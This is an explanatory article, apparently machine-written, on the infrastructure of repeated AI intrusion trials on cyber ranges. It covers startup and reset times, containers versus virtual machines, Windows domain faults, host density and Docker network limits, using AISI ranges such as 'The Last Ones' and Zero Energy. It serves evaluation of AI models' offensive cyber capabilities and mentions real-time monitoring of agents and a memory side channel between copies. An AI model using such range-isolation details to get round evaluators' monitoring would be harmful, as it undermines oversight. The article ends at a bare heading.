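# Startup time, host density and cloud cost as limits on repeated AI intrusion trials

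## What one intrusion trial consists of and what it uses

To test whether an AI model can break into a computer network, evaluators build a practice network, called a cyber range, and let the model attack it, usually many times. The range is a group of simulated computers with planted weaknesses. How often evaluators can repeat the attack depends on how quickly the range starts, how many copies fit on one server, and how much each attempt costs.

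Cyber ranges, which existed before AI agents, are simulated versions of an organisation's network and software. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education (NICE), describes them as places where people can practise security skills legally and firms can test products. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) says that training people is probably still the largest market for ranges. The talk is about the ranges of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Ghanem complains that many training ranges exist to demonstrate one particular weakness and leave the attacker little to explore, whereas an attack on a real company network consists largely of exploring.

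An AI agent here is a language model plus a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. A trial, or run, is one attempt by one agent on a freshly reset range, up to a fixed limit of time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A campaign is all the trials that evaluators plan to answer one question, such as how often a given model completes a given range. A host is a simulated computer inside the range, and a server is the physical or rented machine that runs the hosts.

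### The running example

AISI's range "The Last Ones" serves as the example throughout, because the institute has published its size, limits and scoring method. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 hosts across 4 subnets (separate sections of the network). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the institute wrote with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. An agent may use up to 100 million tokens per run. Tokens add up quickly because the agent's growing transcript usually goes back to the model at every turn, and the same text is counted each time.

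AISI said in April 2026 that it built "The Last Ones" at this size because even expert-level single tasks test one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many hosts. It therefore runs from the first survey of the network to its complete takeover, although the agent starts with a foothold inside. Ghanem said there are many ways to get initial access, and the institute cares about what an agent can do once it is inside.

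"The Last Ones" is an easy range by current standards. It has no active defenders or defensive software, an agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the builders planted a route for the agent to find. UK AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed it by the summer of 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes it as a small, weakly defended company network and reports that two models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder successor with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

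### How the agent reaches the range, and how evaluators score it

The model and Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, both run outside the range. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation mainly as a security measure. The model writes a command, Inspect runs it on the host the evaluators have given the agent and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. On Zero Energy, the agent's host ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security-testing tools. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it had a network connection but no account on the company's Windows systems.

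A trial occupies two sets of hardware at once. The model runs on its provider's machines or on graphics processors that the evaluator rents, and the range runs on ordinary servers. While the model generates its next command, the range is mostly idle but still takes up memory.

The link between the agent and the hosts can fail, and the failure can look like the agent's mistake. A command may take too long because the agent chose it poorly or because the server was too busy to reply. AISI's *Sandboxes*, part of Inspect's documentation, describes a field in which the software running the hosts can record which of these happened, so that scorers can exclude infrastructure failures from the results. If an evaluator packs too many hosts onto one server and ignores this difference, the scores will reflect the server's limits as well as the agent's ability.

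The simplest way to score a trial is with a flag, a secret string hidden on a host. The agent succeeds if it returns the right string, which a program can check by comparing text. Ghanem identifies a drawback: the result is yes or no, so an agent that almost succeeded scores the same as one that did nothing. Zero Energy also has an all-or-nothing goal, which is to recover the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password.

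AISI also counts steps on "The Last Ones". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots the average number of the 32 steps a model has completed over ten runs against the tokens it has used, with named milestones marked. This shows differences between models that would all count as failures if scored only on capturing a flag. AISI acknowledges in the same post that when a model stalls, the curve doesn't show whether it lacked the security skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long task. Counting steps also assumes an order, and Happe and Cito (2025) object in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, a survey of 19 papers, that real attacks branch and run in parallel. They add that a scorer looking for a particular tool will miss an agent that does the same job with a newer one, and they advise defining each step by its result. If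 a range has no planted attack path, its builders can hardly list the steps in advance.

### Containers and virtual machines

The hosts of a range can be containers or virtual machines, and most of the differences in speed, price and the number of hosts that fit on a server follow from that choice. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares the server's kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and allots memory and processor time to programs. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel and reserved memory, created and run by software called a hypervisor.

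| | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shares the server's kernel with all the other containers | Runs its own |
| Memory | Draws on the server's common pool as its processes need it | Has an amount set aside for it, with room for a complete operating system |
| Disk | Shares the files of the image it started from and stores only its own changes | Has a virtual disk with a complete operating system, unless the evaluator arranges for copies to share one |

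A Windows domain is a group of Windows computers that rely on one central directory of accounts. These computers need Windows kernels, which a container on a Linux server does not have, so Happe and Cito find that choosing containers effectively rules out Windows test cases. A container also shares its kernel with the server and every other container on it, so an attack on that kernel is an attack on all of them. For this reason, they recommend virtual machines wherever system-level attacks are part of the test.

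Inspect can work with containers or virtual machines. AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation lists Docker and Kubernetes among the options for containers, and Vagrant and Proxmox for virtual machines. Proxmox, a free server platform, can run both containers and virtual machines. AISI chose virtual machines for its ranges, but on Zero Energy it had to switch off a Windows protection that depends on virtualization because, according to Help Net Security, the protection worked badly under nested virtualization. In that setup, one hypervisor runs inside a virtual machine managed by another.

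### The life of a trial

Before any trial, the evaluators describe the task and its infrastructure in configuration files (Inspect Cyber, AISI's add-on for security tests, needs only two), check that the range is solvable, and build or download the disk images. Inspect builds or downloads the images once for each configuration, however many trials follow. This preparation mostly takes staff time and disk space. Every trial then goes through the same six stages.

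1. Create or restore the network. The software makes a new copy of every host and connects the copies, or returns an existing set to a saved state. This is heavy work for the server's disks and processors, and from here on the copy takes up memory.

2. Wait until its services answer. A host that has started is not yet a host that works: a Windows computer cannot log anyone in to the domain until the machine that keeps the accounts is up and responding. If the agent begins too early, it may find a service silent, conclude that nothing is there and never come back to it. Memory and processors are busy during the wait, but the agent has not spent a token.

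3. Run the agent. This is normally the longest stage by far. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security; the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. The range holds its memory for the whole of that time, and the agent draws on the token budget and on whatever rate of requests the model's provider allows. Someone or something may also have to keep watch, as AISI has done in real time since the security changes it set out in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

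4. Score the result. Comparing a string takes no time worth counting. Reading through the agent's transcript to see how far it got takes staff hours, or more tokens if another model does the reading. Where the score depends on the state of a host, the range has to stay up until the check is over.

5. Save the logs. These need storage, and they need it promptly. Inspect writes finished trials to the log less often when many run side by side, so AISI warns that an interruption will then leave fewer of them recoverable.

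6. Destroy or reset the network. This gives the memory and disk space back. If someone interrupts the clean-up, the hosts can remain after the trial has ended, which on a rented server means paying for machines that nobody is using. Inspect makes a last attempt to remove them when the whole task ends, and AISI also provides a command for removing them by hand.

Only the third stage produces evidence about the agent. The other stages are overhead, and how much they matter depends on how long they take relative to the run. Ten minutes of startup adds about 1% to the length of a fifteen-hour attack but 50% to that of a twenty-minute one.

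### Why repeat a trial, and why from a clean copy

A model will not attack the same range the same way twice. Its choice of words involves chance, and a small difference in an early command can lead it to a different host and line of attack. Chance also affects how the targets respond. Happe and Cito give the example of a well-known Windows exploit that often fails and sometimes crashes the machine, making it unavailable for the rest of the attack.

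Results can vary widely between runs of the same model. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average over ten attempts, but UK AISI and CAISI saw it complete all 32 steps in one of them. The other nine must have averaged about step 15. An evaluator who ran only one trial could have concluded either that the model was capable of taking the whole network or that it wasn't, depending on the run. Even so, most of the papers in Happe and Cito's survey that state a number of runs report six or fewer per model, and two report only one.

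Repeated trials measure the same thing only if each starts from the same state. An agent that has worked on a network for hours leaves behind changed passwords, crashed services, its own files and compromised machines. The next agent might find part of the attack path already open, or a host it needs down, so its score would depend on what the previous agent did. Agents working at the same time would interfere with each other in the same way, so parallel trials each need their own copy of the network. Inspect gives every trial its own set of hosts.

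A clean copy also reproduces any fault in the original. Help Net Security reports that the router in Zero Energy had a configuration error that let agents reach protected systems from their starting host without first compromising the outward-facing machines. Resetting the range does not remove such an error, and running more trials does not average it out, which is a reason to check the range before the campaign starts. The copies can differ in some details. Happe and Cito suggest changing user names, host names and passwords between copies so that a model cannot benefit from having seen a published range in its training data. The difficulty of the attack should stay the same.

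### Calendar time, server capacity and money

Of the three limits on how many trials an evaluator can run, calendar time is often the least flexible, since AISI may have only a short window with a model before its release, as Ghanem notes. The range has to be built before that window opens. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to AISI's account in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

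Server capacity limits how many trials can run at the same time. Ten copies of "The Last Ones" have about 200 hosts in total, and all of them need memory at once. Trials also cost money for servers, licences for Windows and other commercial software, and tokens. Ten runs at the full token limit would use a billion tokens.

An evaluator can shorten a set of trials by using more memory to run them in parallel. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts on Zero Energy. Twelve runs of the median length would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days, one after another on a single copy. On twelve copies at once, they would take less than a day, though in practice the total time would depend on the slowest run. The evaluator would need twelve times the memory during that time, but the tokens would cost the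 same.

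## Measuring how long a network takes to start and reset

People use "startup time" to mean how long any of three jobs takes. Building a range means installing the operating systems and software, creating accounts and planting weaknesses, which evaluators do once for each version of the range. Starting a copy means turning the finished disk images into a running network. Resetting means returning a used copy to its clean state for the next trial. The same network can take hours to build, minutes to start and seconds to reset, so a planner needs to know which job a published figure covers.

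The planner also needs to know at what point each measurement ended. A hypervisor lists a virtual machine as running as soon as it switches on, well before anyone can log in. For a trial, the measurement should run until an agent could carry out every step the designers intended to be possible, but most published measurements stop earlier.

### Containers

Docker, the most widely used container software, starts a container by first creating namespaces, which give the container its own view of processes, network and files. It then limits processor time and memory, adds a thin writable layer on top of the image's read-only files, connects the network and launches the first program. The container uses the server's kernel, which is already running, so no operating system has to boot.

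Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, timed container starts on rented Microsoft Azure machines with two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, starting each of three images 50 times. With the images already on disk, the average start took 554 to 568 milliseconds on a solid-state disk and 1.16 to 1.33 seconds on a hard disk. Creating the namespaces took only about 8 milliseconds, and image size, which ranged from 5 to 155 MB, made almost no difference on the solid-state disk.

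*The Lazy Pod That Lies* (2026), a study of containers that serve language models, found that startup time grew in proportion to image size when the server had to download the image, but was about 11 seconds for images of any size already on the server. It is therefore worth copying the images to every server before a campaign.

Eleven seconds is still about twenty times Khan's figure, mostly because the two measurements stop at different points. *The Lazy Pod That Lies* breaks five starts down into stages. The container had started within about a second, but the service inside it was ready only after a median of 11.8 seconds. The program had to read its model file, and Kubernetes, which manages containers across servers, checked for readiness only at intervals. Containers in a range rarely hold language models, but a mail server or a database also has to load after its container starts.

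A container that fills a database as it starts could take much longer. Khan measured a median write speed of 1.1 MB per second in the container's own layer, against 194 MB per second in a directory that Docker connects from the server's disk. At those speeds, writing a 256 MB file takes nearly four minutes in the container's layer and just over a second in the connected directory. Speeds in the container's layer varied so much that their average was about twenty times their median, which makes the median unreliable for planning and is a reason to time one's own range.

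Khan started containers one at a time, but a training range needs many at once. *A novel autonomous container-based platform for cybersecurity training and research* (Chouliaras, 2023) compared containers with virtual machines on such a range. One container took 9 seconds and ten took 16, while one virtual machine took 17 seconds and ten took 77. Each virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory. The paper describes two test computers, a data-centre server and a laptop, but does not make clear which one produced the figures. It calls the growth for virtual machines exponential, but the times rise almost linearly, by about seven seconds per additional machine.

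To reset a container range, the software deletes the containers and creates new ones from the unchanged images. *The Cyber Range Lite*, a poster by Martucci, Magnusson and colleagues about a teaching range at Karlstad University, reports an average reset time of 30 seconds. Each student's network had 21 services (five with exercises, fifteen decoys and one for remote access), and 42 students shared a server with 40 processor cores. The poster doesn't give the slowest reset time or the number of students who reset at once. Students on the university's previous range shared virtual machines and left files behind for each other, so staff restored the range, apparently every 12 to 24 hours.

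### Virtual machines

A virtual machine takes more steps to start. The hypervisor sets aside memory and creates a virtual disk, network card and other devices. Start-up code then loads a kernel, which detects the devices and loads their drivers. The first program can then run and start the services.

Engineers can cut much of this for Linux. Firecracker, Amazon's hypervisor for very small virtual machines (microVMs), loads a trimmed Linux kernel directly and imitates only a few devices. The 2020 paper *Firecracker* describes tests on a server with 48 cores and 384 GB of memory. When 50 microVMs launched at once, 99% of those configured in advance booted within 146 milliseconds. Timing ended when the kernel started the first program, before any services were running, and the microVMs had no network connection. The ordinary Ubuntu 18.04 kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same test,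 partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker does not imitate.

Manco, Lupu and colleagues (2017), in *My VM is Lighter (and Safer) than your Container*, started a thousand virtual machines one after another on a server with 128 GB of memory. They kept the disk images in memory so that a slow disk would not affect the result. The first ordinary Debian Linux machine took 0.5 seconds to create and 1.5 seconds to boot, compared with about 0.2 seconds for a Docker container. The thousandth took 42 seconds just to create, even though the other 999 were idle. Much of the delay came from a central register in which their hypervisor, Xen, recorded every machine. After they removed the register and reworked the rest of the software, their smallest virtual machine booted in 2.3 milliseconds. Startup times measured on an empty server may therefore be much shorter than those on a full one.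 Few evaluators will run a thousand hosts on one server, but ten copies of "The Last Ones" have about 200.

These savings come from stripping down Linux, so a Windows network gains little from them. In *Sandboxing the Cyberspace for Cybersecurity Education and Learning*, Karagiannis, Magkos and colleagues ran Windows hosts by putting KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, inside a container. This makes the machines easier to manage, but Windows still has to boot.

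The largest set of Windows measurements comes from rented cloud machines. *An Empirical Analysis of VM Startup Times in Public IaaS Clouds* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 300,000 timings from each of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, collected over three months of 2020. Each timing runs from the request for a machine to the first successful remote login, which is much closer to what an evaluator needs than the end of the kernel's boot.

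| Average time to first login | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| New Linux machine | 55.9 s | 124.1 s |
| New Windows machine | 89.7 s | 107.5 s |
| Stopped Linux machine, restarted | 34.0 s | 32.8 s |
| Stopped Windows machine, restarted | 24.5 s | 22.2 s |

Windows accepted a login in under half a minute once its disk was in place, faster than Linux. The figures are six years old and come from Windows Server 2016, but they suggest that a plain Windows boot accounts for little of the long waits people associate with Windows ranges.

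Average start times don't show two effects that matter for a campaign. Hao and colleagues found that Google cached recently used disk images for roughly 70 to 100 minutes, so a machine started faster if another had recently been requested from the same image. An evaluator who times five starts in a row will probably underestimate how long the first start takes the next morning. They also found that some AWS machines took much longer to start than the rest, and a network isn't ready until its slowest host is. If each host independently has a 5% chance of a slow start, a 20-host network has a 64% chance of at least one.

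### What a Windows domain adds

In a Windows domain, the startup order matters as well as the speed of each host. The domain controller, which stores the accounts and checks logins, has to start first. The name service, which translates names into network addresses and usually runs on the same machine, has to start next. The other computers, called members, use the name service to find the controller and then authenticate to the controller. A member that boots too early may show a normal login screen even though every domain login fails, and it may not try the controller again for some time.

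Databases, web servers and other services that run under domain accounts can start only after the domain controller is running. Scheduled jobs, such as scripts that imitate employees by logging in or opening files, start last. If the planted attack route depends on a job that runs every fifteen minutes, the range may be incomplete for up to fifteen minutes after every service is responding.

Based on the AWS figures, a network needs at least roughly three minutes before any application or scheduled job is ready, if the controller takes 90 seconds to accept a login and the members then take another 90 seconds in parallel. A range with several domains that trust one another will need longer.

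The times published for public Windows labs are mostly build times. Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice lab from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, has five virtual machines. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, a guide for users of the Ludus range software, gives a few hours for GOAD's own installer. For a different lab, Dracarys, Ludus gives about 30 minutes on "decent hardware", without specifying the hardware further. *Automating the provisioning of Active Directory labs in Azure*, a blog post by christophetd, gives 15 to 20 minutes for a lab of Windows Server 2019 and Windows 10 machines in Microsoft's cloud.

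These installers begin with templates, which are disk images with an operating system but no domain. Making the templates can add up to a few hours, according to Ludus. A fuller template shortens every later deployment. ThruntOps' *Installation Guide*, from a small lab project, describes a Windows Server template that already contains Microsoft's updates. It takes two to three hours to make and saves 30 to 60 minutes per deployment, so two to six deployments recover the time spent making it.

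Running the whole installer again before each trial produces a clean network, but it also exposes every trial to installation faults, because installers depend on outside downloads and on dozens of steps that can fail. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), a set of instructions for reproducing a study that used GOAD, records that Microsoft withdrew one of the necessary downloads during the study, and the researchers had to remove it from the installer. Ludus warns of a Windows bug that stops the Dracarys installation until the user has updated the domain controller, which takes another 30 minutes or more. Even when installation succeeds, two builds a month apart may not contain the same software. Building once, checking the result and copying it avoids both problems. GOAD's makers can't supply finished images because its Windows evaluation licences last only 180 days, so each evaluator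 has to do the first build.

### Snapshots, linked clones and ready copies

A virtual machine snapshot can save the disk alone or the memory as well. Restoring a disk-only snapshot gives the host clean files, but it has to boot again, in the right order with the other hosts. If the snapshot includes memory, the hypervisor returns the machine to its running state, with its services started and its users logged in, which skips the boot and most of the wait for the domain to come up. Ludus advises users to take a snapshot of GOAD as soon as it is installed, before anyone attacks it.

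Reading the saved memory also takes time. Orange Cyberdefense asks for at least 24 GB of memory for GOAD. If the snapshot includes all of it and the disk reads 1 GB per second, one copy takes 24 seconds to restore, and ten copies restored together from the same disk take four minutes. Some hypervisors start the machine immediately and load its memory as needed, but the loading then continues during the first minutes of the trial and may slow the hosts' replies. Manco and colleagues could resume virtual machines in 25 milliseconds because the machines were very small.

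Linked clones save the time spent copying disks. A full copy of GOAD's disks writes about 77 GB, which takes more than a minute at 1 GB per second. A linked clone starts out almost empty, reads what it needs from the shared original and stores only its own changes. The GOAD settings in *Proxmox Lab*, a home-lab guide by the blogger 0xBEN, have full copying switched off. Linked clones still have to boot, and when many boot together they read from the same original disk. Nobody can alter or delete that disk while clones depend on it.

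The third method is to start copies before anyone needs them. Amazon does this even with Firecracker's boot time of about 125 milliseconds, because customers of its Lambda service, which runs short programs on demand, would notice the delay. *Firecracker* sizes the pool with Little's law, a result from the study of queues:

average number of copies being prepared = copies needed per unit of time × time to prepare one

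Suppose twelve trials run at once and a network takes ten minutes to start. If each trial lasts eight hours, a new one begins every 40 minutes on average. The formula then gives an average of a quarter of a copy in preparation, so one spare will usually be enough. If each trial lasts five minutes, 2.4 trials begin every minute and 24 copies are in preparation, twice as many as are in use. Because the formula gives an average, an evaluator whose trials tend to end together needs more spares than it indicates.

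A pool removes the wait but does not get more trials out of the same memory. In the five-minute case, 36 copies (12 running and 24 starting) complete 144 trials an hour, or four per copy. Without a pool, each copy would spend ten minutes starting and five running, and would also complete four an hour. If memory is the limit, only a faster start or reset helps. Idle copies also cost money on rented servers.

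While copies wait in a pool, their scheduled jobs keep running, their logs grow and their login sessions expire, so an agent given a ten-hour-old copy may face a slightly different network from an agent given a ten-minute-old one. Amazon replaces each Lambda environment after at most twelve hours. A range also needs an age limit for its copies, short enough that nothing on the planted route changes within it.

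### When a bad start looks like a failed agent

*Proxmox Lab*, by 0xBEN, describes a setup of GOAD in which one program created the Windows machines and a second began configuring them before they had finished booting. The second program reported the machines as unreachable, although their addresses and the firewall rules were correct. The configuration worked when 0xBEN ran it again. If an agent sees the same kind of error and gives up on the host instead of retrying as a person could, an evaluator who later reads the transcript will think the agent overlooked the way in.

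Restoring a snapshot with saved memory can break logins, because each host's clock may continue from the moment of the snapshot. Windows domains check logins with Kerberos, a protocol that issues time-limited tickets. By default, a ticket lasts ten hours, and Windows rejects a login if two computers' clocks differ by more than five minutes. Logins work while all the clocks are wrong by the same amount, but if some hosts correct their clocks before others, the gap can make logins between them fail even with valid passwords. Once all the clocks are right, any tickets in the saved memory that are more than ten hours old have expired. A simulated employee who was logged in at the time of the snapshot may then lose access until the session renews its tickets, along with any planted route that used the session.

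Software licences in a snapshot can also expire. An evaluation copy of Windows Server shuts itself down every hour once its 180 days have run out, so a trial could begin normally and lose its hosts partway through.

Hosts can lose their connection to a Windows domain when evaluators copy or restore them one by one. Two members cloned from a machine that had already joined the domain have the same name and account, and each can disconnect the other. Each member also shares a secret with the domain controller, and Windows changes that secret every 30 days by default. If an evaluator restores a member to a point before a change but does not restore the controller, the two can no longer authenticate each other. Taking snapshots of all the hosts at the same moment and restoring them together prevents this. Copies of a whole network can safely have identical names and addresses if no traffic passes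 between them.

| Fault | What the trial's log contains | What it looks like | Check before the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service is not ready | Refused connections or timeouts early on, and no later attempt | The agent gave up on a promising host | Send a normal request to every service |
| Clocks disagree | Login errors with a correct password | The agent copied or used the password wrongly | Compare all clocks with the controller's |
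| Tickets have expired | A session exists but gives no access | The agent failed to use what it had found | Have each simulated user open a file |
| Two hosts share an identity | The same command works, then fails | The agent was inconsistent | List names and accounts and look for duplicates |
| Only part of the domain went back | One host rejects every domain account | The agent missed the next step | Log in to each member with a test account |
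| A licence has expired | Hosts vanish at intervals | The agent crashed them | Read the remaining licence period |

It makes sense to run these checks from the agent's own host, since a service that the controller can reach may still be unreachable from there. The checks should use only harmless requests. Following the planted attack route from end to end is the best test of a range, but it changes passwords and leaves files behind, so it should be done on a separate copy after the build. Checking every 30 seconds adds an average of 15 seconds to the wait, which matters in short trials.

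A copy that doesn't pass the checks within a fixed time should be reset, and the attempt should be logged as an infrastructure failure with no score. This decision is made before the agent acts, so it can't depend on how well the agent performs. Faults that appear later are harder to judge because the agent may have caused them. If a service was healthy at the start and down at the end, someone has to read that host's logs to find out why.

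### How much of a campaign goes on starting

Let s be the time from the end of one trial until a copy of the network is ready for the next, including reset and checks, and let r be the length of a trial. The share of the copy's time that produces no evidence about the agent is s/(s + r). The table gives this share for five values of s.

| Time to get ready (s) | 5-minute run | 1-hour run | 8-hour run |
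|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (a few containers) | 1.6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30 seconds (the Karlstad reset) | 9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 minutes (a new cloud machine) | 29% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 minutes (a Windows domain, assumed) | 67% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 hours (a complete rebuild, assumed) | 97% | 75% | 27% |

For short tasks, the choice between containers and virtual machines can determine how many trials are possible. Cutting the start time from ten minutes to five seconds almost triples the number of trials a copy of the network can complete in a day if each run lasts five minutes, but adds only 2% if each run lasts eight hours.

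Debugging a range consists almost entirely of short runs. An engineer who changes one setting, waits ten minutes for the network to start and tests the result for two minutes spends 83% of the time waiting. A snapshot taken just before the faulty step can shorten that wait, even if the evaluators never use snapshots in the campaign itself.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks many times and rewarding its successes, so the wait for a network to get ready is repeated with each attempt. Running 10,000 five-minute attempts on 100 copies of the network takes 25 hours if each copy needs ten minutes to get ready before each attempt, and about eight and a half hours if it needs five seconds. The expensive processors that train the model may sit idle for part of the extra time.

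Startup speed hardly matters for long attacks on realistic networks. Halving a ten-minute start would save five minutes of a fifteen-hour run on Zero Energy, whereas one undetected fault at the start could waste the whole run and its tokens. Evaluators running trials of that length do better to allow a longer start, so that every service has time to settle and they can run thorough checks.

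## Working out how many copies fit on a server

When trials last many hours, the length of a campaign depends mainly on how many copies of the range can run at once. That number depends on host density, the number of hosts one server can run at the same time without distorting the results.

Suppose a campaign has N trials and the evaluator has room for K copies of the range. If all the trials are equally long, they go through in rounds of K:

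elapsed time = ⌈N/K⌉ × (s + r)

As before, s is a copy's startup time and r is the length of a trial. The half-brackets mean rounding up, which is needed because a round with only one trial takes as long as a full one. The table gives the result for ten 8-hour trials, leaving out startup time.

| Copies at once (K) | Rounds | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 hours |
| 2 | 5 | 40 hours |
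| 3 | 4 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 24 hours |
| 5 to 9 | 2 | 16 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 8 hours |

An evaluator with room for five copies gains nothing from adding four more, but a tenth copy halves the time.

Trials differ in length, and a copy that finishes early can start its next trial immediately. The campaign then takes at least the total trial time divided by K, and at most that figure plus (K − 1)/K times the longest trial. If ten trials average 8 hours and the longest lasts 15, two copies need between 40 and 47.5 hours. Ten copies need 15 hours, the length of the longest trial.

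### Finding the resource that runs out first

A server can run out of memory, processor time, disk throughput or network addresses. The number of copies that fit, K, is the smallest result of dividing the server's supply of each resource by the amount one copy needs.

This example uses a server with 64 processor threads, which let it work on 64 streams of instructions at once, and 247 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). Microsoft's *Dsv6-series* lists a rented machine of nearly this size, with 64 virtual processors and 256 GB. The range has 20 hosts on 4 subnets, like "The Last Ones". Each host gets 4 GiB in the virtual machine version and 0.5 GiB in the container version, which is the limit AISI uses in most of its sample configurations.

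The example reserves 16 GiB of memory for the server's operating system and hypervisor, and a fifth of the processor time for spikes. It assumes that the disk reads 1 GiB per second and that all the copies must start within five minutes. The processor and disk needs in the table are guesses that an evaluator would replace with measurements.

| Resource | Available | One VM copy needs | VM copies that fit | One container copy needs | Container copies that fit |
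|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 231 GiB | 80 GiB | 2 | 10 GiB | 23 |
| Processor | 51 threads | 6 threads | 8 | 2 threads | 25 |
| Disk reads at startup | 300 GiB | 40 GiB | 7 | 4 GiB | 75 |
| Docker networks | 30 by default | none | no limit | 4 | 7 |

Memory limits the virtual machines to two copies. Three copies would take 240 GiB, leaving only 7 GiB for the server and the hypervisor's overhead from running 60 machines. The assumed 4 GiB per host is modest, since Orange Cyberdefense's minimum for the five machines of GOAD is 24 GB, or 4.8 GB each. Two copies of a 20-host range still fit at that size.

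Two copies leave 71 GiB of memory idle, 9 GiB less than a third copy needs. If the evaluators can trim each copy from 80 to 77 GiB, for example by giving six Linux hosts 3.5 GiB each instead of 4, a third copy fits and the ten trials take 32 hours instead of 40. Such savings are worth looking for whenever the leftover memory is nearly enough for another copy.

In this example, Docker's default network settings limit the server to seven container copies, even though it has plenty of memory for more. Once the evaluators change those settings, ten copies fit easily and the campaign takes about 8 hours.

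Processor demand is the hardest of these figures to guess, because a range is idle between the model's commands for much of each trial. One measurement comes from the Karlstad teaching range, where Martucci and colleagues report that a server supporting 42 students and 8 guests used on average 20–50% of its processor time and about 100 GB of its 755 GB of memory. If all 50 people had a network of 21 services running, each network took about 2 GB and each service less than 100 MB. At that rate, adding users would have exhausted the server's processor time before its memory.

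Those figures are averages for students, who do not work day and night. An agent guessing passwords or compiling a program can keep several threads busy for hours, and agents on parallel copies of the same range may reach that stage at about the same time.

Disk demand peaks when the copies start, but an evaluator can start them a few minutes apart and lose little time in an eight-hour trial. Demand can rise again if simulated employees open files or Windows machines install updates, so the builders should switch off any scheduled job that the range does not need.

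### Docker's limit on networks

Docker gives each new network a block of addresses from a fixed supply. In *Error response from daemon*, a thread on Docker's user forum, one participant created 30 networks with the default settings and got an error on the 31st. After deleting one, they could create another.

The example range needs a network for each of its four subnets, so seven copies use 28 networks and an eighth fails. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges built from Docker containers, with 15 to 23 hosts and 3 to 7 networks each. A server with default settings would hold ten copies of the range with three networks but only four of the one with seven. One copy of each of the eight ranges would need 39 networks, more than the default settings allow.

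AISI advises Inspect users to configure Docker's address pools if they plan to run more than about 30 containers at once. For multi-host ranges, counting networks is safer than counting containers, because a range with several subnets can use up the available networks after a few copies, while a single container without network access needs none.

Dividing the addresses into smaller blocks solves this problem. A sample configuration in the same thread splits two address pools into 256 networks each, with room for about 250 hosts per network. Ten copies of the seven-network range would use 70 of those 512 networks. Docker cannot assign blocks that overlap with networks the server already uses.

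Networks left over from earlier runs can also use up the supply. Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers together, creates a network for each project by default. That network remains until someone removes the project, according to a second forum thread, *Error*. A campaign that crashes several times can run out of networks even when few containers are running. Virtual machines avoid this limit if each copy has its own virtual switches, because isolated copies can all use the same addresses.

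### Promising more memory than the server has

Overcommitment means assigning hosts more memory or processor time in total than the server has. It works as long as the hosts do not all use their full share at once.

For each container, the software records how much memory to reserve and a separate limit above which the kernel kills a process in the container. An evaluator can reserve 0.5 GiB for each of 200 containers and let any of them briefly use up to 1.5 GiB. The reservations add up to 100 GiB and the limits to 300 GiB, which is more than the example server has, but all 200 containers are unlikely to reach their limits at once.

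Virtual machines are harder to overcommit because each one runs a complete operating system that treats its memory as its own. Windows fills spare memory with recently used files, and the hypervisor cannot tell those apart from data that a program needs. Hypervisors have two main ways of getting memory back:

- A small driver inside the virtual machine, known as a balloon, claims memory from the operating system and hands it to the hypervisor. The operating system then drops cached files or moves data to its disk.
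- The server's kernel looks for identical blocks of memory in different machines and keeps one copy of each. If a machine later changes a shared block, the kernel gives it a separate copy.

Memory sharing can save memory in a campaign because ten copies of one range run the same operating systems and programs, but the saving shrinks as the copies diverge. In the example, three copies need 240 GiB without sharing, and the server has 231 GiB for them. If sharing saves 10% just after startup, the copies need 216 GiB and fit. If the saving falls to 2% after several hours of attacks, they need about 235 GiB and no longer fit.

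When the server runs short of memory, it starts moving data from memory to disk, which can slow every virtual machine on it, or the kernel kills a process to free memory. Under KVM, each virtual machine is a single process on the server, so the kernel may shut one down in the middle of a trial. It tends to choose a process that uses a lot of memory, and in a Windows range that could be the domain controller.

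Sharing also weakens the separation between copies. Writing to a shared block takes slightly longer than writing to a private one, and security researchers have used that delay to infer what another machine has in memory. This risk alone gives evaluators a reason to leave sharing off when they test very capable agents.

Overcommitting processor time is safer than overcommitting memory, because virtual machines can take turns using the processors. Forty virtual machines with two virtual processors each could use 80 threads, more than the server's 64, but few of them are busy at the same moment. When too many are busy, commands take longer, which does little harm to the results unless a delay exceeds a time limit. An evaluator can therefore usually overcommit processors moderately. During scored trials, the virtual machines' total memory should not exceed the server's, though overcommitting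 memory is reasonable while engineers are debugging a range.

### Whole servers and nested virtualization

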